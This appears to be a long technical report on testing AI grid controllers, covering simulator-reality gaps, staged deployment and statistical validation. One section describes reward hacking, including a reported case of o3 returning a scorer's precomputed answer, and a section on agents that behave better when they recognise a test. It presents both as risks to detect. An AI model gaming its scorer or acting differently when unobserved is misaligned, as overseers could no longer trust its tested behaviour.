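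The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting, with between one and twelve AI-enabled companies on each side. The system's total benefit rose and stayed high when only a few companies were AI-enabled. It rose faster when more were, but more of the simulations later dropped to a much worse state and never recovered.

The wide choice of actions explains the drops. If a company has 1,000 bad options and picks each with a probability of one in 100,000, it makes a bad choice on 1% of its turns. When a company can make only small changes, the next company can correct its mistakes, but a company that can choose anything may make a mistake too large for the others to offset. When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI-enabled companies to small changes as well, the drops disappeared, though the final benefit was lower than with a few unrestricted AI-enabled companies. Giving the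 AI-enabled companies other advantages, such as more frequent turns or better communications, did not cause the drops.

This is a reason to test for the effect, but it is not a forecast for real grids. Tapia and colleagues used a single algorithm, and by "AI" they mean a wider choice of actions, not a trained system. They could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study they built on, and no line or substation in their simulation can fail. A grid company can still repeat its own tests with two, ten and fifty copies of a controller, because problems may appear only when many are in use.

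### When an agent exploits an error in the test

Training favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits errors in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects early examples. In one from 1998, an evolutionary program searched for a way to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It found solutions that applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. These solutions scored almost perfectly but would have destroyed a real aircraft.

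A grid controller could do something similar in RL2Grid, where a line disconnects only after it stays overloaded for too many steps in a row. The controller might learn to overload a line, relieve it for one step, and overload it again. A real line would still be hot from the previous overload and would keep sagging towards the trees.

Language-model agents can also exploit the scoring program. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. To guard against this, Trashchenkov removes the answers and scoring code from the area where the agent works, but warns that a determined agent could still search the rest of the computer for them.

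When an agent exploits an error in the simulator, its results often look too good. It may exceed a physical limit, or its score may jump during training while the separate count of overloads rises. Testers can review the actions that produced the best scores, check that generation matches demand plus losses, and run the same actions in a second simulator with shorter time steps. If the advantage disappears in the second simulator, it probably came from an error in the first. Testers then correct the error and retrain the agent, since the old policy may depend on that error.

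A scoring error can also make a good agent look bad. In one of Trashchenkov's unseen cases, all three agents correctly identified the faulty section of a line, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it had misplaced the fault by one node. The program meant to check the scoring used the same code, so it made the same mistake. Trashchenkov recommends suspecting the test whenever every agent fails in the same way. A person still has to check, because all three agents also failed a task about charging electric vehicles in which the test was correct.

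### When an agent recognises the test

An agent that can tell a test from real work may behave better during the test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. This figure doesn't measure whether the model acted on that possibility, and the tests did not involve grid control. But a simulated grid can be easy to recognise, because researchers have used the same few test grids for decades and language models have been trained on text about them.

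Suppose an agent runs a simulated grid for 1,000 days. On 960 days, its written reasoning mentions a possible test, and it breaks a safety rule twice. On the other 40 days, it also breaks a rule twice. The overall violation rate is 0.4%, but it is 0.2% when the agent suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. The higher rate could better predict its behavior on a real grid, where it might have less reason to suspect a test. But two violations are too few to be sure, and the 40 days may have been harder in other ways.

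To check whether an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can run the same simulated day twice, once as an obvious test and once with realistic names, recorded measurements and the routine messages of a working control room. If the agent breaks more rules in the realistic version, the obvious test overstates how well it follows them. If it doesn't, the result is only modestly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests, and its written reasoning may not reveal this.

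A small trained controller has no concept of a test, but it can still respond to accidental differences between the simulator and the grid. For example, simulated voltage readings may never be missing or late, so testers should add gaps, delays and noise. For either kind of system, the company can enforce the most important limits outside the agent, using the same program in the simulator and on the real grid. Those limits hold whether or not the agent classifies its situation as a test.

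## When real grids behaved differently from their simulations

A controller can pass every simulated test and still fail on the real grid because the simulator was wrong. The simulated grid may survive a disturbance that would bring down the real one (a missed failure), or fail under one that the real grid would survive (a false alarm). Most published cases are missed failures, because these cause accidents that engineers then investigate. A false alarm usually makes a company change its plans, so nobody finds out that the danger wasn't real.

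### Inverters whose settings differed from the files

NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants on North American grids unexpectedly cut their output. The plants dropped nearly 15,000 MW in total, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. NERC counts poor component models and poor study practices among the contributing causes.

In one of these disturbances, near Odessa, Texas, in June 2022, many solar plants failed to ride through a short circuit elsewhere on the grid. Riding through means staying connected and supplying power while the voltage briefly drops, which grid operators expect plants to do. Shattuck, writing as a senior engineer at NERC, reports in *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that the plants studied totaled about 1,700 MW and that none of their phasor or EMT component models could reproduce what they did. NERC's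 formal report on the event makes a weaker claim about the EMT models. EMT simulations can include the fast controls that phasor simulations leave out, so if Shattuck is right, those controls or their settings must have been missing or wrong, and the time step was not the main problem.

NERC later asked plant owners which settings were actually on their equipment. For 150 plants, it compared the answers with the files that owners had prepared for simulation and with the interconnection-wide files, which planners use to simulate an entire connected grid.

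| Setting | Equipment and owner's file agree | Owner's file and interconnection-wide file agree | Equipment and interconnection-wide file agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Droop gain above normal frequency | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Droop gain below normal frequency | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Frequency at which the response to a drop begins | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| Frequency at which the response to a rise begins | 40% | 70% | 33% |
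| Low voltage at which ride-through mode begins | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| High voltage at which ride-through mode begins | 52% | 66% | 37% |

Even the 87% is less impressive than it looks, because on/off flags often match by chance. If two unrelated lists each had the response switched on for 80% of plants, they would still agree on about 68% of them.

The droop gain determines how strongly a plant changes its output when the frequency moves. Above normal frequency, a plant with rated power $P_r$ changes its output by

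$$\Delta P = -K\,\frac{f - f_0 - b}{f_0}\,P_r,$$

where $K$ is the gain, $f_0$ the normal frequency and $b$ the deadband, a small deviation that the plant ignores. Suppose a 60 Hz grid suddenly loses 1,500 MW of demand, and only a 30 GW fleet of solar plants responds. With a gain of 20 and a deadband of 0.036 Hz, the fleet has cut its output by 1,500 MW once the frequency reaches about 60.19 Hz, and the rise stops there. If the gain on the real equipment is 10, the frequency has to rise to about 60.34 Hz. Any plant with a relay set at 60.3 Hz would stay connected in the simulation and trip on the real grid. If the file has the lower gain and the equipment the higher one, the simulation gives a false alarm.

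For most settings in the table, much of the disagreement is between the equipment and the owner's file, so planners could copy every file perfectly and still simulate a plant with the wrong settings. The gain above normal frequency is worse than the others because more than half of its matches are also lost in the second step, from the owner's file to the planner.

Some of the mismatches may be errors in the survey. Many owners did not have their settings available, and several relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. The percentages also count only matches, so they don't show how far apart the other values were. But an owner who cannot find a plant's settings is unlikely to have given planners an accurate component model of it.

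NERC also found that about two-thirds of the protection settings did not use the full capability of the inverters. Engineers who base trip limits on what the manufacturer says the equipment can withstand will therefore often simulate a tougher plant than the real one.

### Data centres that disconnected themselves

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a grid in the eastern United States lost about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the loss to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. The line's protection cleared the short circuit within 42 milliseconds, then automatically reconnected the line in case the fault had gone. The fault was still there, and the controls at the two ends of the line made three attempts each, so the area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage fell to between 25% and 40%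 of normal.

All of the lost demand came from data centres, and their own equipment disconnected them. A data centre switches to batteries when the voltage dips and normally returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. At some of these data centres, the equipment also counted the dips. Three within a minute typically triggered a switch to backup power that lasted until a person reconnected the data centre to the grid. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then disconnected and did not return for hours.

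The line's reclosing controls and the data centres' counters both worked as designed. To predict the result, a simulator would have had to model both devices and a fault that kept coming back for at least 16 seconds. A simulation of one short circuit would never have triggered a counter set to three, however small its time steps. Such a counter would also not have reached three if the controls had left more than a minute between each round of reclosing attempts.

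NERC reports that grid operators had not anticipated a loss of demand on this scale, and that planners had historically prepared for sudden losses of generation instead. The grid coped, with frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz and voltage at 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring the voltage down.

A much larger loss followed two years later, on 22 July 2026. According to a preliminary account from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia failed and its protection correctly removed it from service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, which is less than the sum of those two figures but still the largest loss of this kind in its history. A simulation that included only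 the data centres' response to low voltage would have missed the second wave.

A grid company whose customers could disconnect thousands of megawatts of demand together should add that case to the tests of its reactor controller. Such a disconnection makes voltage jump, whereas on 28 April 2025 it rose over tens of seconds.

On 4 May 2026, between these two events, NERC issued an alert about "computational loads", a term that covers data centres and cryptocurrency mines. It was a Level 3 alert, the highest of three levels, which NERC's board must approve (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). A lower-level alert in September 2025 had shown that many grid companies had no specific procedures for simulating or commissioning these loads.

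NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) sets out seven actions. Several would correct gaps that the 2024 event exposed:

- Planners should collect the settings of backup power supplies and protective devices, including when a data centre reconnects, and should simulate computers separately from cooling equipment.
- They should look for faults after which many data centres would leave together, and add those losses to the events they study.
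- A change in a data centre's size, settings or use should trigger a new study. One example is a cryptocurrency mine that becomes a site for training AI.
- Transmission owners should test new sites, if possible by moving the voltage 10% up and down with the computers running, and should install recorders that capture how the site behaves in a disturbance.

The remaining actions cover communication with data centres in emergencies and coordination of protection. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and answer its questions by 3 August, but the actions are voluntary and NERC cannot penalise companies for declining them. In one action, NERC asks grid companies to ensure that data centres do not lose supply after ordinary faults, but this excludes reductions that the customer's own equipment starts. The exclusion covers the entire 1,500 MW reduction of July 2024. For such reductions, NERC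 asks transmission owners to work with customers on improvements where possible.

In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by 31 December. PJM does not expect requirements for riding through voltage dips until 2027.

### What engineers had studied before the Iberian blackout

The published findings do not support listing the Iberian blackout as another case in which a simulation wrongly showed a grid to be safe. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the expert panel's factual report, says that operational planning had shown no N-1 violations, meaning that engineers had checked whether the grid would survive the loss of any single component and it had passed. Digital Substation's account of the final report of March 2026 agrees.

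An N-1 check starts from a particular state of the grid and removes one component at a time. It can be right about every case and still be of little use for understanding 28 April. Before the first large trip, voltages were already rising because many plants were reducing their output together, and no single component had failed. By the time the transformer near Granada tripped, the grid was probably no longer in the state the planners had checked.

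Much less is known about the tools that operators used on the day. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, explains that control rooms typically run automatic security studies every five or ten minutes. Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and several actions in quick succession can fall between one study and the next. EPRI notes that the reports it reviewed, which came out before the panel's final one, do not document which tools Spain's transmission operator had or how they performed. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.

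The accounts of the panel's work describe no earlier study that simulated an overvoltage cascade and wrongly found the grid safe. The better-supported explanation is that nobody had studied that failure mode closely enough, a planning failure that replacing the simulator would not have prevented.

EPRI reports that Spanish voltages had already exceeded their limits repeatedly and that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers. Each trip was a chance to compare a relay's behaviour with its component model. The panel recommends that grid operators routinely investigate unexpected trips, even when nothing else goes wrong.

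If an engineer had simulated the cascade a month before it happened, using settings taken from the rules, the simulated plants would have stayed connected up to the required voltage. Some of the real plants tripped below that voltage, and some tripped without the delay that lets a brief peak pass. The simulated power stations would also have controlled voltage better than the real ones. According to POWER Magazine, several large conventional generators reached the required reactive power less than 75% of the time.

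Even a simulator with the right settings would have had little room for error. The Spanish limit for the 400 kV grid was 435 kV, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The highest permitted grid voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level above which a plant was allowed to disconnect. An engineer using a simulator accurate to within 5 kV could not have known which side of the limit a plant would be on.

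Chiaramello and Rosiere (2026), of the French grid operator RTE, report that a simulation run after the blackout closely reproduced the recorded measurements. They started from a snapshot of the Iberian grid and used Dynaωo, an open-source simulator that models how the grid changes over time. The panel's voltage study also used Dynaωo. The result is encouraging but not a full validation, because RTE develops Dynaωo and their summary gives no error figures.

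Digital Substation reports that measurements were too sparse for the panel to fully reproduce the oscillations earlier in the event. In the last minute or so, local distribution grids' demand on the transmission grid rose by about 317 MW, which the panel attributes only partly to rooftop solar systems that tripped. A simulation has to divide the 317 MW between lost solar output and higher consumption, and different divisions could give nearly the same voltages on the transmission grid. The close match therefore supports the panel's account of the main mechanism more than any particular estimate of how much rooftop solar output was lost.

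*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) presents a method for spotting such a cascade in advance. For each possible event, such as a trip or a reactor switching, the method simulates the voltage at every overvoltage relay and checks whether it will pass the relay's limit before the voltage controls respond. On a 2,000-node test grid, the method reproduced the Iberian mechanism. Engineers can therefore simulate this kind of cascade if their model includes the relays and controls. However, the method's developers already knew what to look for, unlike the engineers who planned for 28 April.

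### Circuits that used effects outside the simulator

Electronic circuits show the same problem, and they are small enough that an experimenter can move a design to another place and test it again. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary program to design a circuit on a real chip with cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 cells and no clock, the regular pulse that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step. The program loaded each candidate onto the chip, tested it with both tones, and bred new candidates from those whose output separated the tones best.

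After a few thousand generations the circuit worked. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. They must have influenced the rest in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. In an ordinary digital simulation, which treats each cell as a logical function with a delay, those cells could not have affected the output. The circuit also performed worse when Thompson loaded it into another part of the same chip, and it needed about 100 more generations to recover.

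*The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave, on a board of transistors with programmable connections. One successful candidate generated no wave of its own. It picked up radio signals from nearby computers, using the board's copper tracks as an aerial, and amplified them. A circuit simulator would have shown no output, because circuit simulations don't include nearby computers.

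An AI agent that exploits a simulator error depends on something absent from the real world, whereas these circuits depended on something the simulator left out. If its supplier kept training it on the real grid, a reactor controller could likewise learn to rely on how a neighbouring solar plant happens to respond, and then fail when the plant's owner changes a setting. Engineers could not reproduce the fault in a simulator that left out the plant's response.

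The circuits are an extreme case because Thompson deliberately removed the usual design constraints, like a clock. Those constraints exist partly to stop a circuit from depending on such details, and engineers design most grid equipment under similar ones. The comparison fits trained controllers better, because training selects whatever works in the environment where it takes place.

### Simulations that matched

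On 8 September 2011, the loss of a 500 kV line in Arizona started an eleven-minute cascade that cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and northern Mexico. *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (FERC and NERC, 2012) compares a simulation of the cascade with recordings from the grid. The simulation followed the recordings very well for most of the cascade, but diverged from them after an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear power station separated San Diego from the grid to the north. It showed neither the shutdown of the reactors nor the collapse of San Diego's grid, because the region's component models left out parts of the scheme.

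The simulator's equations and program were accurate until a device missing from the model acted. A validation report covering only the first ten minutes would have shown the simulator to be very accurate, but it would have been useless for predicting whether San Diego would keep its power.

Three things helped the simulation while it worked. The investigators knew the state of the grid just before the line tripped, which planners have to guess. The region's engineers had been correcting their component models against recordings since the blackout of August 1996. The physics was also relatively easy to simulate, because the cascade ran for minutes through overloaded lines and sagging voltages, and fast inverter controls played little part. The Dynaωo simulation that matched the Iberian blackout also used a known grid state, taken from the snapshot. The panel has recommended a standard procedure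 for saving a common snapshot of the European grid immediately after every major event, so that investigators can start from the right state.

Before the 2011 event, planners' studies had done much worse than the investigators' later simulation, mostly because their inputs differed. The inquiry found that the planners' next-day studies did not adequately represent neighbouring grids or equipment below 100 kV. Transformers that fed a 92 kV network were among the first to overload and trip.

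As with the 1996 blackout, reproducing the event in a simulation afterwards was easier than predicting it, because planners would have had to pick the right failure out of thousands and also get the grid's starting state right.

### Why findings fail to transfer

These cases suggest five causes of failed transfer. Finer time steps would reliably have helped with only one of them.

| Cause | Example | Would finer time steps have helped? |
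|---|---|---|
| A device is missing from the simulator | Dip counters in data centres; the scheme at San Onofre | No |
| A setting is wrong | Droop gains and trip limits of inverters | No |
| The time scale is too coarse | Inverters that misread a distorted wave | Yes |
| Something changed after commissioning | A cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training site | No |
| The conditions have never occurred before | The overvoltage cascade of 28 April 2025 | Only if the component models still hold |

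The time-scale error caused one of the first large losses of solar power. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California short-circuited a transmission line, and the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar generation. NERC attributed roughly 700 MW of this to inverters that measured the frequency from a voltage wave the fault had briefly distorted. They calculated a value below 57 Hz and tripped at once, although the real frequency stayed close to 60 Hz. A phasor simulation doesn't model the wave itself, so the inverters in it would have stayed connected. An EMT simulation could have shown the failure if it had modeled how those inverters calculate frequency.

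Devices missing from the simulation are the hardest to find. The best sources are outside it, such as drawings of the real site, the people who maintain it, and recordings of small disturbances that the simulator fails to reproduce. In the 2024 case, NERC learned about the dip counters by talking to the owners of the data centres.

Wrong settings are much quicker to fix. A technician can read a trip limit from a relay in an afternoon, whereas an EMT simulation of a region may take a team months. Given the agreement rates NERC found, a grid company with a limited budget should probably check the settings of the plants near its reactors before it buys a more detailed simulator.

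A correct setting may become wrong when manufacturers update software, technicians retune controls after a fault, or owners replace equipment. NERC's survey can't show how many of its mismatches arose this way and how many were there from the start. NERC recommends that owners keep the component model accurate for the life of a plant, and that any settings change that affects the plant's performance be studied before it is made. The same precaution applies to retraining the reactor controller.

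Checking a simulator against the present grid cannot fully validate it for conditions that have never occurred. Engineers can extend the validation a little by testing single devices beyond their normal range, as the 10% voltage tests in NERC's alert would do for data centres, but they still have to calculate how a thousand such devices would affect one another under those conditions.

When a grid behaves differently from its simulation, there are often several causes. A simulation of the Iberian cascade that used the rulebook's settings would have had three sources of error: wrong settings, unseen conditions, and missing rooftop systems. Correcting only one might not have changed the result, and an engineer could easily have concluded that the corrected error didn't matter.

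### The price of assuming the worst

When planners do not know how a device will behave, they can assume that it behaves badly. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, does this for data centres, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by the engineer Shalin Savalia. Under ERCOT's rule, planners who doubt a data centre's trip settings assume that it disconnects whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and does not reconnect during the simulation.

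Applied to July 2024, the rule would have predicted that the data centres disconnected at the first dip and stayed disconnected, but most of the lasting loss came at the third. The rule would therefore have predicted a large loss of demand, which the planners' own studies did not, but for the wrong reason. If the first attempt to reconnect the line had succeeded, the rule would probably have predicted a large loss that did not happen.

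False alarms can delay a customer's connection or make a company pay for equipment it doesn't need. Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon, calls the assumption "penalizing by design" and urges owners to document what their sites can withstand, since planners will then use the real figures. Amazon would benefit from less pessimistic assumptions, but the proposal would also give planners better data.

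An assumption that is cautious for one question can be reckless for another. Suppose that a line trips and leaves a 400 kV substation at 372 kV, below its lower limit of 380. A group of data centres nearby draws 1,000 MW and 300 Mvar. If the planner assumes that they disconnect, the simulated voltage recovers by roughly

$$\frac{XQ}{V} = \frac{16 \times 300}{400} = 12 \text{ kV},$$

with the 16-ohm reactance from the earlier example. The simulated substation settles at 384 kV and passes. If the real data centres ride through the dip, they keep drawing reactive power and the voltage stays at 372 kV. The pessimistic assumption about the data centres has produced a missed failure.

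The grid company can treat the data centres' response like any other uncertain setting instead of assuming one response. It runs each simulated afternoon with both responses and accepts the reactor controller only if the voltage stays within limits in every run.

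## Moving from simulation to limited real use

Once the reactor controller has passed its simulated tests, the grid company can move it to the real grid in five stages. Engineers first replay recorded events to it, then test it with real equipment wired to a simulator, and then try it on an isolated test grid. Next, it runs alongside the operators without acting. It switches reactors on the real grid only in the last stage, and within narrow limits.

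*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), advises grid companies to match human supervision to the harm a mistake could do. An AI that writes text messages about power cuts can run by itself, but a person should supervise one that controls a transmission breaker. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart et al., 2026) turns this advice into worksheets that sort uses of AI into four levels of consequence. The reactor controller operates transmission breakers, so skipping a stage is hard to justify.

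### Recorded events

In a replay, engineers feed the controller old measurements in the order the control room received them and record what it would have done. Real records contain errors that a simulator's output usually lacks. For example, Stewart and colleagues note that a zero in a measurement database may only mean that a sensor was offline. A controller that treated it as a voltage of zero might disconnect every reactor it could, which would push the real voltage up.

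Recorded data does not change in response to the controller's actions. Suppose the recorded voltage climbs from 418 to 426 kV, and the controller would have connected a reactor at 420 kV. The reactor would have lowered the voltage by about 6 kV, but the next reading in the record is 421 kV. The controller may then try to connect a second reactor and a third, because the first seems to have done nothing. Only the controller's first departure from what the operators did is therefore good evidence. To judge later ones, engineers have to load the recorded state into a simulator and simulate the grid's response.

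### Hardware in the loop

A hardware-in-the-loop test combines a simulated grid with real equipment. The simulator calculates the voltage at the point where a device would connect, and an amplifier produces that voltage at the device's terminals. Sensors measure the current the device draws, and the simulator uses the measurement to calculate the next voltage. If each step represents 50 microseconds, the simulator must finish it within 50 microseconds, which limits how large and detailed the simulated grid can be.

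This stage can reveal delays and how the real device behaves, including any protective function the supplier left out of its component model. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an AI controller that coordinates inverters and batteries to regulate voltage. After testing it in simulation, the team connected it to commercial inverters and a real-time simulator and checked whether it still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, an engineer on the project, said simulations capture a grid's dynamics but not really its communication problems.

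The test bench can cause failures of its own. Let $Z_s$ be the impedance of the simulated grid (its total opposition to alternating current) and $Z_h$ the impedance of the real device. If the amplifier's voltage is wrong by $e$, the device's current is wrong by $e/Z_h$, and the size of the error in the simulator's next voltage is

$$\left|\frac{Z_s}{Z_h}\right| e.$$

With 2 ohms in the simulator and 10 in the device, the error shrinks to a fifth on each pass. With 3 ohms in the simulator and 2 in the device, it grows by half on each pass, and the bench starts to oscillate even if the device would be stable on a real grid. Engineers should rule this out before they attribute an oscillation to the device.

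### An isolated test grid

A laboratory bench has room for only a few devices. On an isolated test grid, the lines, transformers, breakers and relays are all real, and engineers can cause a short circuit without cutting off any customers. INL has such a grid, rated up to 138 kV. *Test bed to bolster grid resiliency and security* (Himmelstein, 2022) reports that the grid has 16 miles of transmission line and up to 32 miles of distribution line that engineers can rearrange.

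INL intends to use this grid to test AI. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes Testing for AI Grid Resilience, a voluntary programme that aims to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management. These risks include plausible but wrong recommendations and attackers who manipulate an AI system's data. At a workshop in 2025, many suppliers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools. INL and its industry partners then launched a project called AMARANTH, with funding from the US Department of Energy, to address the industry's concerns about AI safety and resilience.

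INL does not appear to have published test results from either programme since Huffman's article of August 2025. The closest thing is the notice for a talk by Jenkins (2026), *AI Safety on the Electric Power Grid*, about how INL and the software supplier AVEVA assessed the safety of AI models on the grid, but the notice includes no findings. The white paper and the workbook offer guidance, not test results, so there is still no public evidence of how many faults the test grid finds that cheaper tests miss.

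Other US laboratories have opened testbeds in the meantime. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduces Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support grid operations and planning. Three months later, the department announced Mjölnir's successor, Stormbreaker, in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Stormbreaker extends the testing to language models and AI agents. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly NREL, runs a cyber range that connects grid-scale hardware to simulated grids and communications networks.

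INL's test grid is full-scale but too small to reproduce the voltage rise of a national grid. A transmission line supplies reactive power in proportion to its length and the square of its voltage. With typical values, 16 miles (26 km) of 138 kV line supply less than 2 Mvar, while 100 km of 400 kV line supply about 60 Mvar. Tests there could still show whether the reactor controller's commands reach the breakers and whether relays respond as expected.

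### Working beside the operators

In shadow mode, the controller receives live measurements and records what it would do, while operators continue to run the grid. Stewart and colleagues suggest doing this for some months. Engineers choose the events for a replay, and they tend to choose interesting ones with good data. Live operation also includes uneventful days, failed sensors and changes of season. When the controller and an operator disagree, engineers can ask the operator for the reason that same day. It may be something the measurements don't show, such as a maintenance crew working at the substation.

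Shadow mode shares the main weakness of replay because the grid still follows the operators' actions. A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Stewart and colleagues give 99% correct recommendations as an example of a criterion for granting an AI system more autonomy. If the reactor controller switches 20 times a day, this would allow one wrong action every five days. It would be better to count dangerous recommendations separately and accept none.

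When the controller starts to act, operators can approve each action first. This is a sensible start, but it cannot be permanent, because the company is buying the controller to switch reactors faster than people can. Later, operators can instead approve limits in advance. For example, the controller may switch only two of the six reactors, and it may never connect one below 400 kV or disconnect one above 410 kV. A separate program enforces the limits, and an operator can turn the controller off at any time.

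Stewart and colleagues recommend that an AI system hand control to a person or a conservative rule when its output looks abnormal or its confidence is low. For a fast rise in voltage, the rule is safer, because a person might take over with only seconds left. The 415 kV rule from the baseline tests would be adequate.

This is the first stage at which the rest of the grid can respond to the controller. Owners of solar plants may notice that voltages have changed and adjust their own equipment. Each switching also tests the simulator. If individual measurements of the fall in voltage have a standard deviation of 1 kV, the average of 25 switchings has a standard error of 0.2 kV. If the simulator predicted a fall of 6 kV and was wrong by 0.6 kV, the error would be easy to detect because it is three times the standard error.

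Before each stage begins, the company should decide what would stop the process.

| Stage | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|
| Replay of recorded events | The controller proposes a harmful action because a reading is missing, late or wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | The total delay is longer than the simulated tests assumed, or a real device trips where its component model stayed connected |
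| Isolated test grid | A relay, a breaker or another controller responds in a way that no simulation showed |
| Alongside operators | A simulation of a disagreement shows that the controller would have broken a voltage limit that the operators kept |
| Action within narrow limits | The voltage leaves its permitted range after an action, or the measured effect differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance |

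Engineers who correct the simulator after a stop need to rerun the tests that relied on it. If they retrain the controller, they also need to test it in simulation again.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Real trials can also correct the simulated failure rate. For some trials, engineers record a real afternoon with the controller at work, then simulate the same afternoon from the same starting state. On a live grid, a "failure" has to be mild, such as a substation whose voltage stays outside 380 to 420 kV for more than a minute.

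Let $f$ be 1 if a simulated trial fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the same for a real trial. With $N$ simulated trials and $n$ paired ones, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the simulated failure rate, and the second is the mean difference between real and simulated results. If the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions that matter, the correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

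Suppose the controller fails in 2.0% of a very large number of simulated afternoons, and 200 paired trials turn out as follows.

| | Fails in simulation | Does not fail in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 3 | 6 |
| Does not fail in reality | 2 | 189 |

The mean difference is $(6-2)/200$, or 2.0 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4.0%. The difference $y-f$ is 1 or −1 in eight trials and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard error of

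$$\sqrt{\frac{8/200 - 0.02^2}{200}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 points. The real trials alone contain nine failures. They give a rate of 4.5% with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the large simulation has added almost nothing. It would have helped more if it had failed on the same afternoons as the real grid. If eight trials had failed in both places, one only in reality and one only in simulation, the standard error would have been 0.7 points. Matching that with real trials alone would take about 860 of them.

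Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a weight chosen to give the smallest error. With that weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes and $N$ counts only the simulated trials without a real partner. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.43, so even unlimited simulation removes only 18% of the variance. The weighted estimate is 4.2%, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

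Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the unweighted correction on a real robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The arm picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and the researchers simulated the same tasks. For one control program, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. Combining 60 paired evaluations with 700 further simulated ones reduced the width of the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete success. This took over 25% fewer real trials than getting an equally narrow interval from real trials alone. For a second program, with a correlation of 0.59, the method took more than 20% fewer.

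When the hardest starting position was left out for the second program, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations were no help. The robot did well from the other positions, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences. This is discouraging for safety work, because a good controller's few failures may likewise depend on details that the simulator gets wrong.

Simulators that learn to predict video of a robot's surroundings need the same correction. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one whose predictions agreed with how well real robots followed instructions but underestimated how often the robots completed the task. The program that judges whether a simulated task succeeded can also introduce errors.

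Pairing is not always possible. An updated controller, for instance, may have few real trials of its own, while its predecessor has thousands. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on simulations, older versions and related machines to predict real outcomes, then corrects its predictions using real trials of the current version that were kept out of the training. In tests on driving and robot arms, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. A grid company could use the old controller's record this way, but it would still need some real trials of the new one.

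Engineers may prefer to run their few real trials where failure looks likely. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses easy-to-run tests on a stand-in system to help choose such trials. This makes sense for finding failures, but a plain average over the chosen trials would no longer correct the estimate of the overall failure rate, because dangerous conditions would be overrepresented. Engineers would have to reweight the results by how often those conditions occur in real use.

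The correction is least useful for very rare failures. If nothing fails in 200 paired trials, in reality or in simulation, the correction and its calculated standard error are both zero, which can be mistaken for certainty. By the Rule of Three, the real failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Luo, Yang and colleagues call this kind of estimate one part of validation, alongside tests of extreme cases and known failure modes.

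### Controllers that moved from simulation to real equipment

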